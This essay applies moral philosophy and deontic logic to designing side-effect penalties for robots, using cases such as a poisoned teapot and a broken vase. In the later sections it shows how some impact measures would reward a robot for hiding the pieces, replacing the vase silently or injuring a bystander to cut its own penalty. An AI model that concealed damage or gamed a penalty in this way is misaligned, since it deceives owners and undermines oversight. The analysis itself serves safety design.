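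A designer could implement the prevailing German view by multiplying d by 1 for the effects of forbidden actions and by 0 for those of permitted ones. An agent that had permission to open the door would then get the same reward whether or not it shut the door afterwards, and if shutting it caused even a slight delay, the agent would have enough reason to leave it open. The designer would also have to go back to listing forbidden actions one by one.

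## Is failing to stop one's own danger a way of doing harm?

German lawyers disagree about whether a driver who abandons an injured pedestrian has committed homicide or only failed to help. Moral philosophers similarly disagree about anyone who creates a danger and then fails to stop it, whether or not they had the right to create it. Many hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal. Under this doctrine, nobody may kill one stranger to save two others, but a rescuer who cannot reach everyone may let one stranger die to save two others.

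The doctrine is about justification rather than blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains this with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Police officers need less justification than other people do to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. In the same way, leaving someone to die for no good reason may be as bad as killing them.

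### The poisoned teapot

Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, describes a case where someone puts poison in a teapot in the morning. The victim drinks from it every afternoon and will die unless the poisoner gives a warning. Suppose two strangers are drowning in a pond, and the poisoner has time either to save them or to warn the victim. Unruh's intuition is that the poisoner should warn the victim, although this saves fewer people. Now suppose two people will drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped in the road. Unruh's intuition is that the poisoner must not drive over the stranger.

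Both answers are hard to justify together. If failing to give the warning is equivalent to killing, the poisoner may not let the victim die to save the two strangers in the pond. But then the poisoner on the road is choosing between killing two people and killing one, and should apparently drive on. If failing to give the warning is only allowing harm, the poisoner should stop the car, but should also save the strangers in the pond instead of warning the victim.

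The case comes from the philosopher Jason Hanna, whose *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015) also considers a version with larger numbers. Someone saves five people instead of one, whom the rescuer had earlier put in danger. By letting that person die, the rescuer becomes a killer. The doctrine forbids killing one person to save five but normally permits letting one die to save five, and it is unclear which of these the rescuer has done. Hanna argues that the most promising answers are difficult to defend. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) explains that arguments that such a case is worse than merely allowing harm also seem to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, while arguments that it is less bad than doing harm seem to imply that it is no worse than allowing it.

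A definition cannot settle this question. In a review of Ingmar Persson's book *From Morality to the End of Reason*, Woollard notes that Jeff McMahan counts something as letting die only if the agent did not cause the victim's need for help. This definition removes the poisoner's ordinary permission to let people die, but it doesn't show how much the poisoner must do for the victim.

### One long act of killing

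One account treats failing to stop one's own danger as the last part of an act of harming. The argument is that if someone poisons a cup of tea and the victim drinks it, the poisoner will have killed someone, not merely let someone die. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, observes that some killings include letting the victim die, because the act takes time to cause death and the killer could intervene in that time but doesn't.

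Doing nothing can be a way of killing. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) quotes a later example of Thomson's, in which a driver's brakes fail with five people on the street ahead. If the driver lets go of the wheel and the car runs them down, the driver cannot plausibly claim to have merely let them die.

The account is less convincing once the agent has finished acting. In the afternoon, the poisoner is no longer doing anything to the tea. Kamm imagines a driver who is thrown from a runaway trolley and lands beside a switch that could divert it. Kamm thinks that a driver who does nothing at that moment lets the people on the track die, but is also their killer because of the earlier driving.

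Babcock finds the same gap in criminal law and calls it the combination problem. Babcock argues that an omission alone should not make anyone a criminal, partly because it exerts no physical force. A bystander might have been able to prevent a punch, but only the attacker's fist broke the victim's nose. The problem is to explain why an omission should create liability when it follows an act, even an innocent one.

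Babcock's suggestion that the omission begins along with the act does not work for Miller, who was asleep. Babcock also suggests that the act itself continues. For example, a driver sets off without noticing that someone has tied a dog to the back of the car, and becomes guilty by driving on after noticing. But that driver is still dragging the dog, whereas the poisoner finished poisoning the tea hours ago. Babcock's last resort is to punish the omission as courts punish an attempt, without treating it as a cause of the harm. That would keep the poisoner liable, but would no longer explain why the poisoner has killed someone.

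### Harming a bystander to save one's own victims

Thomson describes a case that is even harder for this account. A tired surgeon carelessly gives five patients a chemical that destroys their lungs, kidneys or hearts. The surgeon can save them only by killing a healthy young man, in for a check-up, and transplanting his organs. If the surgeon does nothing, the five will die and the surgeon will have killed them. So if letting them die is part of killing them, the surgeon must choose between killing five people and killing one.

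Thomson thinks the surgeon plainly may not operate. This holds even if the surgeon poisoned the patients deliberately, to inherit their money, and now regrets it. The young man has a right not to be killed, and the surgeon may not override it to improve their own moral record.

Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, explains why this is awkward for moral theory. Philosophers often say that nobody may kill one person to stop someone else from killing five, because the rule forbids each agent to kill but doesn't require anyone to minimise the total number of killings. That explanation doesn't help when all the killings would be the same agent's. If the rule required agents to minimise their own killings, the surgeon should operate. Johnson rejects that reading and proposes that the rule depend on the time as well as the agent.

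Thomson had given a similar answer in 1985, arguing that an agent can choose only among the options now available. The surgeon can no longer choose whether to poison the five, only whether to operate or let them die. If they die, the earlier poisoning will have been a killing. Persson finds it mysterious that the present should matter so much. Woollard replies that people's present actions reflect what they are now deciding, whereas they can only limit the effects of their past actions.

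Kamm thinks there are limits on what even someone who is about to kill may do to avoid it. A trolley driver whose brakes have failed may turn away from five people onto a track where the trolley will kill one. But the driver may not stop the trolley by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path, or by setting off a bomb that kills a bystander. Kamm suggests that being about to kill people unjustly gives nobody special permission to kill others, though it may create extra obligations.

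To support this, Kamm considers someone who takes another person's car without permission to drive a patient to hospital. Taking the car is equally permissible whether or not the driver had a duty to help the patient, because the patient's need overrides the owner's right. Similarly, the surgeon has a stronger personal reason than anyone else to save the five, but this does not weaken the young man's right to live.

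Kamm mentions a possible exception. A driver at a junction who must hit either Jim or Joe may toss a coin, but a bystander may not divert a trolley from Joe to Jim. Kamm therefore narrows the claim to cases in which the agent would otherwise kill a greater number of people, and the surgeon's case is still one of them.

However, a rule about what agents do now cannot explain why the poisoner should warn the victim before saving the strangers in the pond. Neither choice would be a new killing, so if the poisoner should put the victim first, the earlier poisoning must still matter in some other way.

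### An allowing that breaches a duty

On a second account, the poisoner allows harm in the afternoon but owes the victim more than a passer-by would. Unruh tentatively favours this account. It explains both of Unruh's intuitions, because people can have a strong duty to help someone without being allowed to harm others to do so. A debtor must repay a loan before giving money to charity, but may not rob a neighbour to repay it.

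It also offers an answer to the combination problem. The act creates the duty and the omission breaches it, so we don't need to show that the omission exerts a force or that the act continues into the afternoon.

Supporters of this view still have to explain why the earlier act creates a duty. Hanna considers and rejects the argument that people who wrong others by endangering them must prevent or offset the harm. Woollard offers an explanation that does not depend on anyone having been wronged. She argues that people may normally allow harm because a duty to prevent it would put their bodies and belongings at everyone else's service. Requiring them to remove a danger that comes from their own body or past behaviour does not put them at others' service in the same way.

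Woollard's explanation fits innocent mistakes better. Unruh imagines that someone mislabelled the jar, so the poisoner thought it contained sugar. Once the poisoner learns the truth, they should still go back to the teapot. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that had permission to open the front door.

Hanna objects that an agent can have a similar duty before doing anything. For example, a person will become violent while sleepwalking unless they buy an expensive drug, but giving the same money away would prevent more harm. It seems they should buy the drug, but they have no victim yet to make amends to. Unruh replies that people can also have duties to those they will foreseeably wrong, as when someone who tends to drive after drinking books a taxi in advance. That seems right, but it means the duty does not come only from what the agent has already done.

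The duty must also be very strong. Unruh thinks the poisoner should save the single victim rather than five strangers, so the victim must count for more than five times as much as a stranger. In another version, five people are about to drink the tea, but the poisoner is only 75% sure that the powder in it was arsenic and not sugar. Five strangers have definitely swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the poisoner may still go back to the teapot. This saves 3.75 lives on average instead of five, so each possible victim must count for at least a third more than a stranger. The idea that people should deal with the dangers they created doesn't explain either figure, and many readers may be less sure than Unruh about the five strangers.

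Another of Hanna's cases is harder. Last week an agent started a danger that is about to kill five people. Five minutes ago the agent pressed a button that began a reaction, which will save the five but kill a sixth person. If the agent now presses another button, the reaction will stop, the sixth person will live and the five will die. The agent has endangered all six, so a special duty to one's own victims does not determine whom to save, and letting the reaction run would save more of them.

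Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would presumably require the agent to stop the reaction. It would be strange to forbid someone to start it but let them leave it running when they could easily stop it. Unruh argues that this may be wrong, because the five are now out of danger and stopping the reaction would endanger them again. Hanna's answer seems better if the reaction has not yet saved anyone, since the five are safe only if it goes on to kill the other person. If it had already saved them, putting them back in danger would be more like laying the unconscious person back on the railway line.

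Hanna suggests that the closer to the present an agent created a danger, the more weight people give to stopping it. Unruh thinks the order of events matters instead. Suppose someone knows that they will endanger five people and later press a button that saves the five by killing another person. It seems permissible for them to disable the button now, even though the danger to the five will begin before the killing would happen.

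### Whoever can best prevent the harm

A third account holds that the agent's past makes no moral difference. Woollard reports that Persson sees "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in caring more about one's own violations of people's rights than about anyone else's. The strangers in the pond would be just as dead as the poisoner's victim, and a poisoner who saved the victim instead would be letting two people die to avoid becoming a killer.

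Persson also considers someone who feels a spasm starting in the finger they have on a trigger. If they don't suppress it, the gun will kill somebody. Persson argues that it cannot matter morally whether the danger comes from inside or outside the person's body. He concludes that helping people is as important as not harming them, which would require far more of everyone than ordinary morality does.

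Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reach a similar conclusion. They think that whoever is best placed to prevent a harm should do so, and that anyone who can prevent only one of two harms should prevent the greater. Unruh notes that utilitarians, who want to maximise overall well-being, would say the poisoner should save the two strangers from the pond and, in the other case, drive over the stranger in the road.

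*What a way to go*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the opposing view decides questions of life and death by "clearly irrelevant metaphysical properties". Another post, *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?*, argues that the difference between doing and allowing harm does not matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. A drowning stranger has no reason to accept a lower chance of rescue because the only person nearby poisoned someone else that morning.

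A case with equal numbers makes this account harder to believe. If the poisoner can save either the victim or one drowning stranger, and nothing else differs, the account implies that the poisoner may toss a coin. Surely the victim has a complaint that the stranger lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a similar test from Kamm, in which a bystander could turn a trolley away from five people and onto another five. If doing and allowing harm were equally hard to justify, the bystander would have no reason to prefer either choice, but it seems clear that they must not turn the trolley.

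Consequentialists can reply by distinguishing what makes an act right from the rules people should follow in daily life. A person who caused a danger often knows about it first, is close by and understands how to stop it. A rule that people should deal with the dangers they cause would therefore prevent a lot of harm, and it would also discourage carelessness. This defends the rule well in ordinary cases, but it gives the poisoner no reason to follow the rule when the poisoner knows that saving the strangers would do more good.

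### What the penalties would make an agent do

Suppose a robot hoses down a path on a freezing morning and the water turns to ice. A jogger is about to slip and sprain a wrist. Nearby, a stranger's heart has stopped for reasons unrelated to the robot. The robot has time to sand the ice or to fetch a defibrillator that will save the stranger, but not both. The penalty measure counts only losses, say 2 for the sprained wrist and 100 for the death.

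The initial inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the robot never hosed the path. In that world, the jogger is unhurt but the stranger dies. The robot therefore incurs a penalty of 2 if it fetches the defibrillator and none if it sands the ice, so it sands the ice and lets the stranger die. If the measure counted every change, the robot would incur a further penalty of 100 for saving the stranger's life.

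Now suppose that five joggers are coming, each about to sprain a wrist, and the robot has no sand. It can stop them only by knocking over a cyclist, who will block the path and break a collarbone. Under the same baseline, the robot's penalty is 10 if it leaves the cyclist alone and 6 if it knocks the cyclist over. Like a surgeon who minimises the number of people they themselves kill, the robot injures someone new to reduce its own total.

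The table shows what four penalties would cost the robot. It chooses whichever option costs less.

| What the robot pays for | Sand the ice | Save the stranger | Leave the cyclist alone | Knock the cyclist over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses it has caused since the start (initial inaction) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Losses its latest action causes (stepwise inaction) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All harm, whoever caused it | 100 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
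| All harm, with extra weight for its own | 100 | 12 | 60 | 120 |

The initial inaction baseline matches the account on which an omission completes an act of harming. It gives the robot a reason to help its own victims, but also lets it injure other people to do so. The stepwise baseline matches a rule that concerns only what the agent does now. It protects the cyclist but gives the robot no reason to sand the ice, even when nobody else needs help. The robot may have been penalised for the ice when it hosed the path, but that penalty is the same whatever it does next. So each baseline reproduces only one of Unruh's two intuitions about the poisoner.

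A penalty for all harm matches the consequentialist reply. It makes the robot save the stranger but also injure the cyclist. It also defeats the purpose of a baseline, which was to filter out harm the agent did not cause. A robot penalised for everyone's injuries would have a reason to leave its work and look for people to rescue.

The last row represents the special-duty account. It multiplies harm from the robot's present action by 20, harm from its earlier actions by 6, and harm caused by others by 1. With these weights, the robot saves the stranger and leaves the cyclist alone. If a death counts as 100, the poisoner warns the victim and lets five strangers die, because the penalty is 500 for the strangers' deaths and would be 600 for the victim's. The poisoner on the road stops the car, because the penalty would be 2,000 for driving over the stranger and 1,200 for letting the two victims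 die.

A designer who used any of these penalties except the one for all harm would have to decide what counts as the agent's own. Unruh argues that an agent can let itself do harm only if it lasts long enough for its earlier acts to remain its own. For example, a city council that bought faulty railway switches years ago is still responsible for replacing them, even if its members have changed. If a fresh copy of the robot took over at noon and the penalty treated it as a new agent, the ice would be part of the copy's starting state, so the copy would not be penalised for it.

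Persson's spasm raises a similar problem. Suppose a robot's raised arm has a worn joint and will fall on a child unless the robot holds the arm up. If the robot does nothing, the arm falls, so neither inaction baseline penalises the robot for the child's injury. Woollard would hold an agent responsible for what its body does, so on that view both baselines are wrong here.

Another limitation is that the weights account for how much harm the agent does and when, but not how it does it. Kamm would let the driver turn the trolley onto one person but not topple a man in front of it, although each choice kills one person to save five. The weights also fail in Thomson's case. The surgeon's penalty would be 3,000 for letting five poisoned patients die but only 2,000 for killing the young man, so the surgeon would operate. Raising the weight on present harm from 20 to 35 would increase the penalty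 for operating to 3,500 and protect the young man, but if there were six patients, the surgeon would operate again.

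## What counts as repair, and how far must it go?

Giving extra weight to harm the agent caused makes it favour its own victims, but doesn't determine what it should do for them. Suppose a household robot bumps a shelf, and a vase that belonged to the owner's grandmother begins to wobble. The robot can steady it. If the vase falls and breaks, the robot can glue it, buy another of the same pattern, pay the owner what it was worth, mend a neighbour's broken vase instead, or hide the pieces and tell nobody.

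Steadying the vase removes the danger before it causes harm. Gluing the broken vase restores what the robot damaged, and so does replacing it if the owner only wants a vase of that pattern. Money compensates the owner for a loss that remains. Mending the neighbour's vase does equal good for someone else. Hiding the pieces helps nobody, although a side-effect penalty may be lower for hiding them than for leaving them on the floor.

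### Why the owner comes first

*The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) gives a classic statement of the duty of reparation. Ross thought that people have several basic kinds of duty, such as keeping promises, helping others and not injuring them, and that any of these can give way to a weightier one in a particular case. Duties of reparation rest on "a previous wrongful act" of one's own. Ross later describes them more broadly, saying that injuring someone creates a special obligation to them. A robot that broke the vase through no fault of its own would owe the owner something only under the broader description.

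Ross argued against consequentialists, who would treat the owner as just one more person the robot could benefit. He imagined someone who can either keep a promise, which would do 1,000 units of good for one person, or break it and do 1,001 units for somebody else. He thought that only a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise, and that people who can't do both should pay their debts before giving to charity. By the same reasoning, the robot should mend the owner's vase first, even if mending the neighbour's would give slightly more pleasure.

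Ross gives no figure for how much larger the difference must be. He offers no proof of the duty because he considers such principles self-evident. The duty also doesn't specify whether the robot owes the owner a repair or money.

### The next best thing

*What is Tort Law For?* (Gardner, 2011) offers a way to work that out. (Tort law lets people claim damages from those who wrong them.) Gardner borrows an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, in which a parent promises to take the children to the beach today but has to spend the day rescuing a student from serious trouble.

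The parent can no longer keep the promise, because it was to go today. But one reason for keeping it was to avoid disappointing the children, and the parent can still limit their disappointment by taking them tomorrow. If no sunny day is coming, the ice rink may do. Gardner argues that people can partly satisfy the reasons behind an obligation, even though they can't partly perform the obligation itself. When someone fails to perform an obligation, those reasons remain, and they are now reasons to do whatever would come closest to satisfying them fully. Gardner calls this the continuity thesis.

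To find the next best thing, the robot has to know why it should not have broken the vase. Suppose the owner keeps flowers in the vase, it belonged to the owner's grandmother, and it would sell for £80. Steadying the vase before it falls satisfies all three reasons. Gluing it back together preserves the grandmother's vase, but the glued vase may leak. A new vase holds flowers but never belonged to the grandmother, and a payment of £80 replaces only the resale value. Mending the neighbour's vase satisfies none of these reasons.

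The robot should therefore normally try first to stop the danger, then to restore what it damaged, then to compensate the owner, and should do good elsewhere only as a last resort. But compensation is sometimes better than restoration. If the vase came from a supermarket and the owner used it only for flowers, a glued vase that leaks is worth less to them than the price of a new one. Slavny (2014), in *Negating and Counterbalancing*, draws a similar distinction between negating a loss and counterbalancing it, and argues that people have moral reasons to care about the difference.

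Gardner gives mostly practical explanations for why courts usually order people who commit torts to pay money, so the practice may not mean that compensation comes first. Courts can supervise a payment more easily than a repair, they can take money from an uncooperative person's wages or bank account, and they don't have to force people who have fallen out to work together. These reasons hardly apply to a robot that its owner can direct.

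Gardner also holds that repairing a wrong never fully equals avoiding it, because some of the original reasons always remain unsatisfied. Other conduct is wrong only if the person doesn't correct it. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster gives the example of a parent who drops a child off at soccer practice and picks her up later. Leaving her there for good would be wrong, but a parent who comes back on time has nothing to make up for. Shutting the front door before the wind rises is like collecting the child, but gluing the vase is different because the owner has already lost something.

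Fornaroli (2024), in *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them*, objects that the continuity thesis does not adequately explain what it means to wrong someone or what wrongdoers then owe. Fornaroli argues instead that wrongdoers must make corrections because they failed to treat other people's moral status as a strict limit on what they could do. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends Gardner against critics who think the thesis gives wrongdoing too small a role.

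The critics have a point. A visitor who found the pieces would have many of the same reasons to glue them, so those reasons can't by themselves explain why the robot must do it. Gardner can reply that only the robot failed to meet an obligation based on those reasons, but then the failure is part of the explanation. The thesis is more convincing as a guide to whether to glue the pieces or pay compensation, once we know who has to act.

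### When a good deed cancels a bad one

People sometimes try to cancel a harm by doing good to someone else. In Foerster's main example, Jeff calculates that giving $200 to animal charities would prevent as much harm to animals as he would cause by eating meat for a year. He eats meat and gives $200 more than he otherwise would.

Foerster asks separately whether Jeff's $200 donation makes it permissible for him to eat meat and whether it keeps him from becoming a worse person overall. Foerster thinks a good enough deed can keep someone from becoming worse if they do it at least partly for the right reasons. Whether it makes the harmful act permissible depends on the moral theory. Consequentialists who compare Jeff's actions with what he would otherwise have done can permit the meat, but only because he would have been unwilling to give the $200 as a vegetarian. Those who consider what he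 could have done can't permit it, because he could have given up meat and donated as well.

The permissibility of a robot's actions matters more to a designer than the robot's moral character. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with another that reduces risk by the same amount, and answer that it depends on the pairing. In a later reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they describe a river where motorboats release a toxin that may harm people downstream. Meg takes her boat out and runs an extractor that removes as much toxin as she adds. Greg makes the same trip but runs his extractor in a different river.

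Meg leaves everyone downstream with the same risk as if she had stayed at home. Greg raises the risk for one group and lowers it for another, and Barry and Cullity doubt that the second change can justify the first. A robot that breaks the owner's vase and mends the neighbour's is in Greg's position.

*Offsetting Harm* (Deigan, 2021) argues that Meg's offsetting does not prevent her boat trip from doing harm. In Deigan's example, a machine is about to give someone a painful zap, which will hurt more the more weight there is on a scale. A passer-by puts a red one-pound weight on the scale and takes a blue one off. The zap hurts no more than it would have done, but the red weight still adds to the pain. Deigan concludes that the objection is to increasing a harm without offsetting the increase. The swap is acceptable because both weights contribute to the same zap, whereas nothing the robot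 does next door contributes to what happened to the owner's vase.

Some reductions don't count, even in a single river. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* describes a case from Barry and Cullity in which the people downstream pay a boat owner to remove 100 units of toxin. The owner does so, then goes boating and releases 100 units. The river is as toxic as if the owner had done nothing, but the people downstream paid for a cleaner one. Barry and Cullity therefore compare the outcome with one in which the owner does only the paid work.

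The conveyor belt story has the same form. If the designer used Barry and Cullity's comparison, the baseline would be a world where the vase is already safely off the belt, and putting it back on would count as damage. But the designer would again have to specify the task effects first.

Barry and Cullity also deny that preventing someone else's release offsets your own. In their example, Ned plans a trip that would release 100 units, and a neighbour pays him to cancel it and then makes the same trip. Berkey agrees that this is wrong if there is no other way to offset the trip, since the neighbour would be using Ned's intended wrongdoing as an excuse. But suppose the neighbour could spend $100 either on running an extractor to offset the trip or on paying Ned to stay at home. Berkey finds it implausible that running the extractor would make the trip permissible while paying Ned would not.

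Berkey's objection is persuasive if everybody knows what Ned will do. A robot would usually have to predict what others will do, and if it gained by preventing damage they were about to cause, it would have a reason to overestimate that damage. A designer may therefore want the stricter rule even if Berkey is right about people.

How soon a repair must happen depends on how quickly the danger can cause harm. Barry and Cullity cite an estimate that one person's lifetime greenhouse gas emissions, if not offset, shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. They calculate that if offsets take effect a year late on average, the remaining harm is about four hours of lost life, because the gas would otherwise stay in the air for more than a thousand years. A robot that left a live wire exposed would have to repair it much sooner, because someone could touch it at any moment.

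Their argument for offsetting emissions also relies on nobody being able to predict who will be worse off, but once the robot has broken the vase, it is clear who has lost something. Even for emissions, *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) argues that emitting and then offsetting never has the same net result as not emitting.

If repair can't reach the person harmed, the case for putting them first is weaker. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, reports Stefánsson's argument that people have stronger reasons to give to highly effective charities than to offset their emissions, mainly because offsetting doesn't reduce the risks for the people those emissions endanger. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that offsetting may satisfy some of the duties owed to particular people, which would still give people a stronger reason to offset. Both arguments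 give the victim priority only to the extent that the repair benefits them.

### How far the robot must go

Other reasons can outweigh the reasons for repair. In one of Gardner's examples, a bus passenger pays too little because of a misunderstanding with the driver. The passenger still has a reason to pay the rest later, but the sum may be too small to justify the paperwork, and paying it may get the driver into trouble.

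A robot may have no welfare of its own to lose, but its time and money belong to somebody. If it spends ten hours gluing a £5 vase, the owner goes without its help for ten hours. If it pays the owner £80 from the household account, it is giving the owner their own money. Real compensation would have to come from someone else, such as the manufacturer, and the robot may only be able to help the owner claim it.

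Repair can also put other people at risk. Suppose the only glue that would hold gives off fumes, and a child with asthma is in the house. The robot should wait until the child is out, even if the owner comes home to a broken vase. Like the poisoner who may not drive over a stranger, it has no right to harm someone else to repair what it has done.

The owner's other belongings need similar protection. Deigan observes that a doctor may amputate a patient's leg without permission to save the patient's life, but not to save the other leg. Similarly, the robot should not break up a second vase to fill a gap in the first unless the owner agrees.

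The owner may not want the repair. They may dislike the vase, or they may prefer a professional restorer, whose work cheap glue could spoil. Gardner says that the person wronged has a right to reparation, and people can usually choose not to exercise a right. So the robot should ask before doing anything hard to reverse. But it should steady a wobbling vase without asking, because the vase would fall before the owner could answer.

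Naiff and Goel see a danger in reversing old changes, so other people's plans also limit how far repair should go. Suppose the robot takes a year to find the last missing piece. In that time the owner has put a lamp where the vase stood and sold a matching vase because the pair was incomplete. To put the glued vase back in its old place, the robot would have to move the lamp, and the other vase would still be gone. It should offer the owner the vase and leave the lamp alone. A late payment of £80 would not disturb anyone's plans, so delay can make compensation better than restoration.

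### How the penalties score each option

Suppose the designer describes the world by two features. The original vase may be whole, glued, in pieces on the floor or in pieces in a cupboard. The robot has £80, which it may keep, pay to the owner or spend on a new vase. This makes twelve possible states. The robot can glue the pieces or move them, but it can't make the original vase whole again or get back money it has spent.

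Under the initial inaction baseline, the original vase is whole, the robot still has the money, and it could reach all twelve states. Breaking the vase puts three of them out of reach, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 3/12, or 0.25. If the robot also pays the owner, it can reach only three states, and the penalty rises to 9/12, or 0.75.

For attainable utility, suppose the designer chooses four goals: having the original vase whole, flowers in a vase, a clear floor and £80. Each is worth 1 if the robot has already achieved it, and 10% less for every step still needed. With the pieces on the floor, for example, the robot needs two steps instead of one to display flowers, so that goal falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The penalty adds up the changes across all four goals.

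| What the robot does | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steadies the vase before it falls | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the pieces on the floor | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| Glues the vase | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Buys a new vase and puts the pieces in a cupboard | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Pays the owner and leaves the pieces on the floor | 0.75 | 2.19 |
| Hides the pieces in a cupboard | 0.25 | 1.09 |

Both measures correctly rank steadying the vase first. Once the vase has broken, relative reachability gives the robot no reason to glue it, because a robot with the pieces could always glue them later. Attainable utility slightly favours gluing, but it also favours hiding the pieces over leaving them where the owner will see them, because hiding them clears the floor.

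Both measures penalise the robot for paying the owner or buying a new vase. They measure what the robot can still do, so they count its loss of £80 but not the owner's gain. As Lindner and colleagues point out, the size of an impact doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Mending the neighbour's vase would earn the robot no credit either, and attainable utility might count it as another change.

The scores depend heavily on how the designer describes the world. If the description left out the money and recorded only whether a vase of that pattern stood on the shelf, buying a new one would count as a complete repair. But undiscounted relative reachability would then give no penalty for the breakage, because it doesn't penalise anything the robot could still reverse.

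### Telling the owner

Lindner and colleagues write that an agent engaged in offsetting "covers up its tracks". They use the phrase for any undoing of earlier effects, but it also points to a weakness in the penalty. The twelve states record where the pieces are but not what the owner knows, so a robot that has boxed up the pieces for the owner to inspect gets the same score as one that has hidden them.

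Adding the owner's knowledge to the description could make matters worse by giving the robot a reason to hide the damage. In the baseline world the vase never breaks, so the owner never hears about a broken vase. A measure that counts every change would therefore penalise the robot further for telling the owner.

One of the older proposals that Naiff and Goel review, from Armstrong and Levinstein, treats an action as low impact if it would be hard to detect afterwards. In symbols, for a future event g and background information b, the designer wants

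P(g | a, b) ≈ P(g | ∅, b)

where a is the agent's action and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose g is the owner phoning an insurer this evening. If the robot hides the pieces well, that call is about as unlikely as if the vase had never broken. If the robot reports the damage, the call becomes much more likely. Unless the robot expects someone to find the pieces, this measure would penalise it more for telling the owner than for hiding them.

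Telling the owner has to be part of the repair because the robot needs to learn whether they want a restorer and how much the vase meant to them. An owner who doesn't know about the damage may also go on relying on the vase. They may promise it to a niece, or fill the glued vase with water and stand it on a piano. By keeping quiet, the robot would then have created a new danger and made the original loss harder to put right.

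A repair can conceal the damage. If the robot replaces the broken vase with one of the same pattern and says nothing, the room will look as it did before, and the owner will go on believing they have their grandmother's vase. The robot will have deceived them about what they cared about most.

Reporting the damage is different from apologising for it. For Gardner, an apology expresses an emotion and makes sense only if the person has that emotion or a reason to feign it. The robot doesn't need to feel remorse to say what it broke, when, and what it has done since.

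How much the robot should report depends on what the owner could do with the information. If it breaks a cheap glass and replaces it with another from the same box, a line in a log is probably enough. If it breaks the grandmother's vase, it should tell the owner promptly, before anyone throws the pieces away. Even a robot that can't mend, replace or pay for the vase can report the damage, just as Levesque and Barnes could have reported the fire they couldn't put out.

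## Can a formal rule forbid damage and also require its repair?

The robot that broke the grandmother's vase had a duty not to break it and, once it had, a duty to repair what it could and tell the owner. The duty to repair is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after someone has violated another obligation. People follow such pairs of rules without difficulty, but logicians have struggled to express them in formal logic.

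### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known example in 1963. It concerns a man whose neighbours need his help, but it applies equally well to the robot.

| | Chisholm's man | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He ought to go and help his neighbours. | It ought not to break the vase. |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | It ought to be that if it doesn't break the vase, it puts no glue on it. |
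| 3 | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | If it breaks the vase, it ought to put glue on it. |
| 4 | He does not go. | It breaks the vase. |

All four sentences could plainly be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. A good formal version should keep both features.

Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, doesn't manage this. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, meaning every world where everything is as it should be. With O for "it is obligatory that", ¬ for "not", b for breaking the vase and g for gluing it, the robot's sentences become:

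1. O(¬b)
2. O(¬b → ¬g)
3. b → O(g)
4. b

In every ideal world, the vase is unbroken (sentence 1) and an unbroken vase gets no glue (sentence 2), so the robot ought not to use glue. But sentences 3 and 4 together imply that it ought to. The logic does not allow both obligations, because the robot cannot both use glue and not use it in the same ideal world.

A logician can remove the contradiction by rewriting sentence 3 in the form of sentence 2, as O(b → g), but sentence 3 then adds nothing to sentence 1. The robot breaks no vase in any ideal world, so "if it breaks the vase, it glues it" is true there because the first half is false. "If it breaks the vase, it burns the house down" is true there for the same reason. The logician can instead rewrite sentence 2 in the form of sentence 3, as ¬b → O(¬g), but that makes sentence 2 redundant. Once the robot has broken the vase, "if it doesn't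 break the vase" is false, so sentence 2 is true whatever its second half is.

A related puzzle, from James Forrester, starts from the idea that a murderer ought at least to murder gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and in standard deontic logic whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory, so the murderer ought to murder. Similarly, a vase can be mended only if it has been broken, so a duty to mend it seems to imply that it ought to have been broken.

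*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) traces the problem to the division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. Once the robot has broken the vase, it can no longer reach an ideal world, but a world with a mended vase is still better than one with the pieces on the floor. A logic of repair therefore has to sort worlds into at least three grades.

### A chain of duties

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, put the grades into the rule itself. They write A ⊗ B to mean that A is obligatory and that B is the reparation if A fails. The robot's rule might be

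vase unbroken ⊗ vase mended ⊗ owner compensated

where each duty applies only if the robot has failed in all the earlier ones. The sign ⊗ works like an "or" whose order matters. In ordinary logic, "the vase is unbroken or mended" treats the two outcomes as equally good, but the chain ranks the first above the second. Governatori and Rotolo also give a rule for building chains. From "keep the vase unbroken" and "if it is not unbroken, mend it", a reasoner may derive the first two links above.

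Their system also has a stricter test for contradictions. Two opposite duties conflict only if neither has a reparation and both can apply at once. The robot must not use glue when the vase is unbroken and must use it when the vase is broken, so under this test the two duties don't conflict.

A reparation has to be possible and different from the violation it repairs. If the second link in the chain is impossible, the chain reduces to the first duty alone. If the second link is the violation itself, as in "don't break the vase, or else break it", every outcome satisfies the chain, so it forbids nothing.

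Lang (2020) later showed how to translate a substantial part of this logic into classical modal logic, so the chains require less new formalism than they seem to. But a chain has to list the remedies in a fixed order, and the best order depends on why the owner valued the vase.

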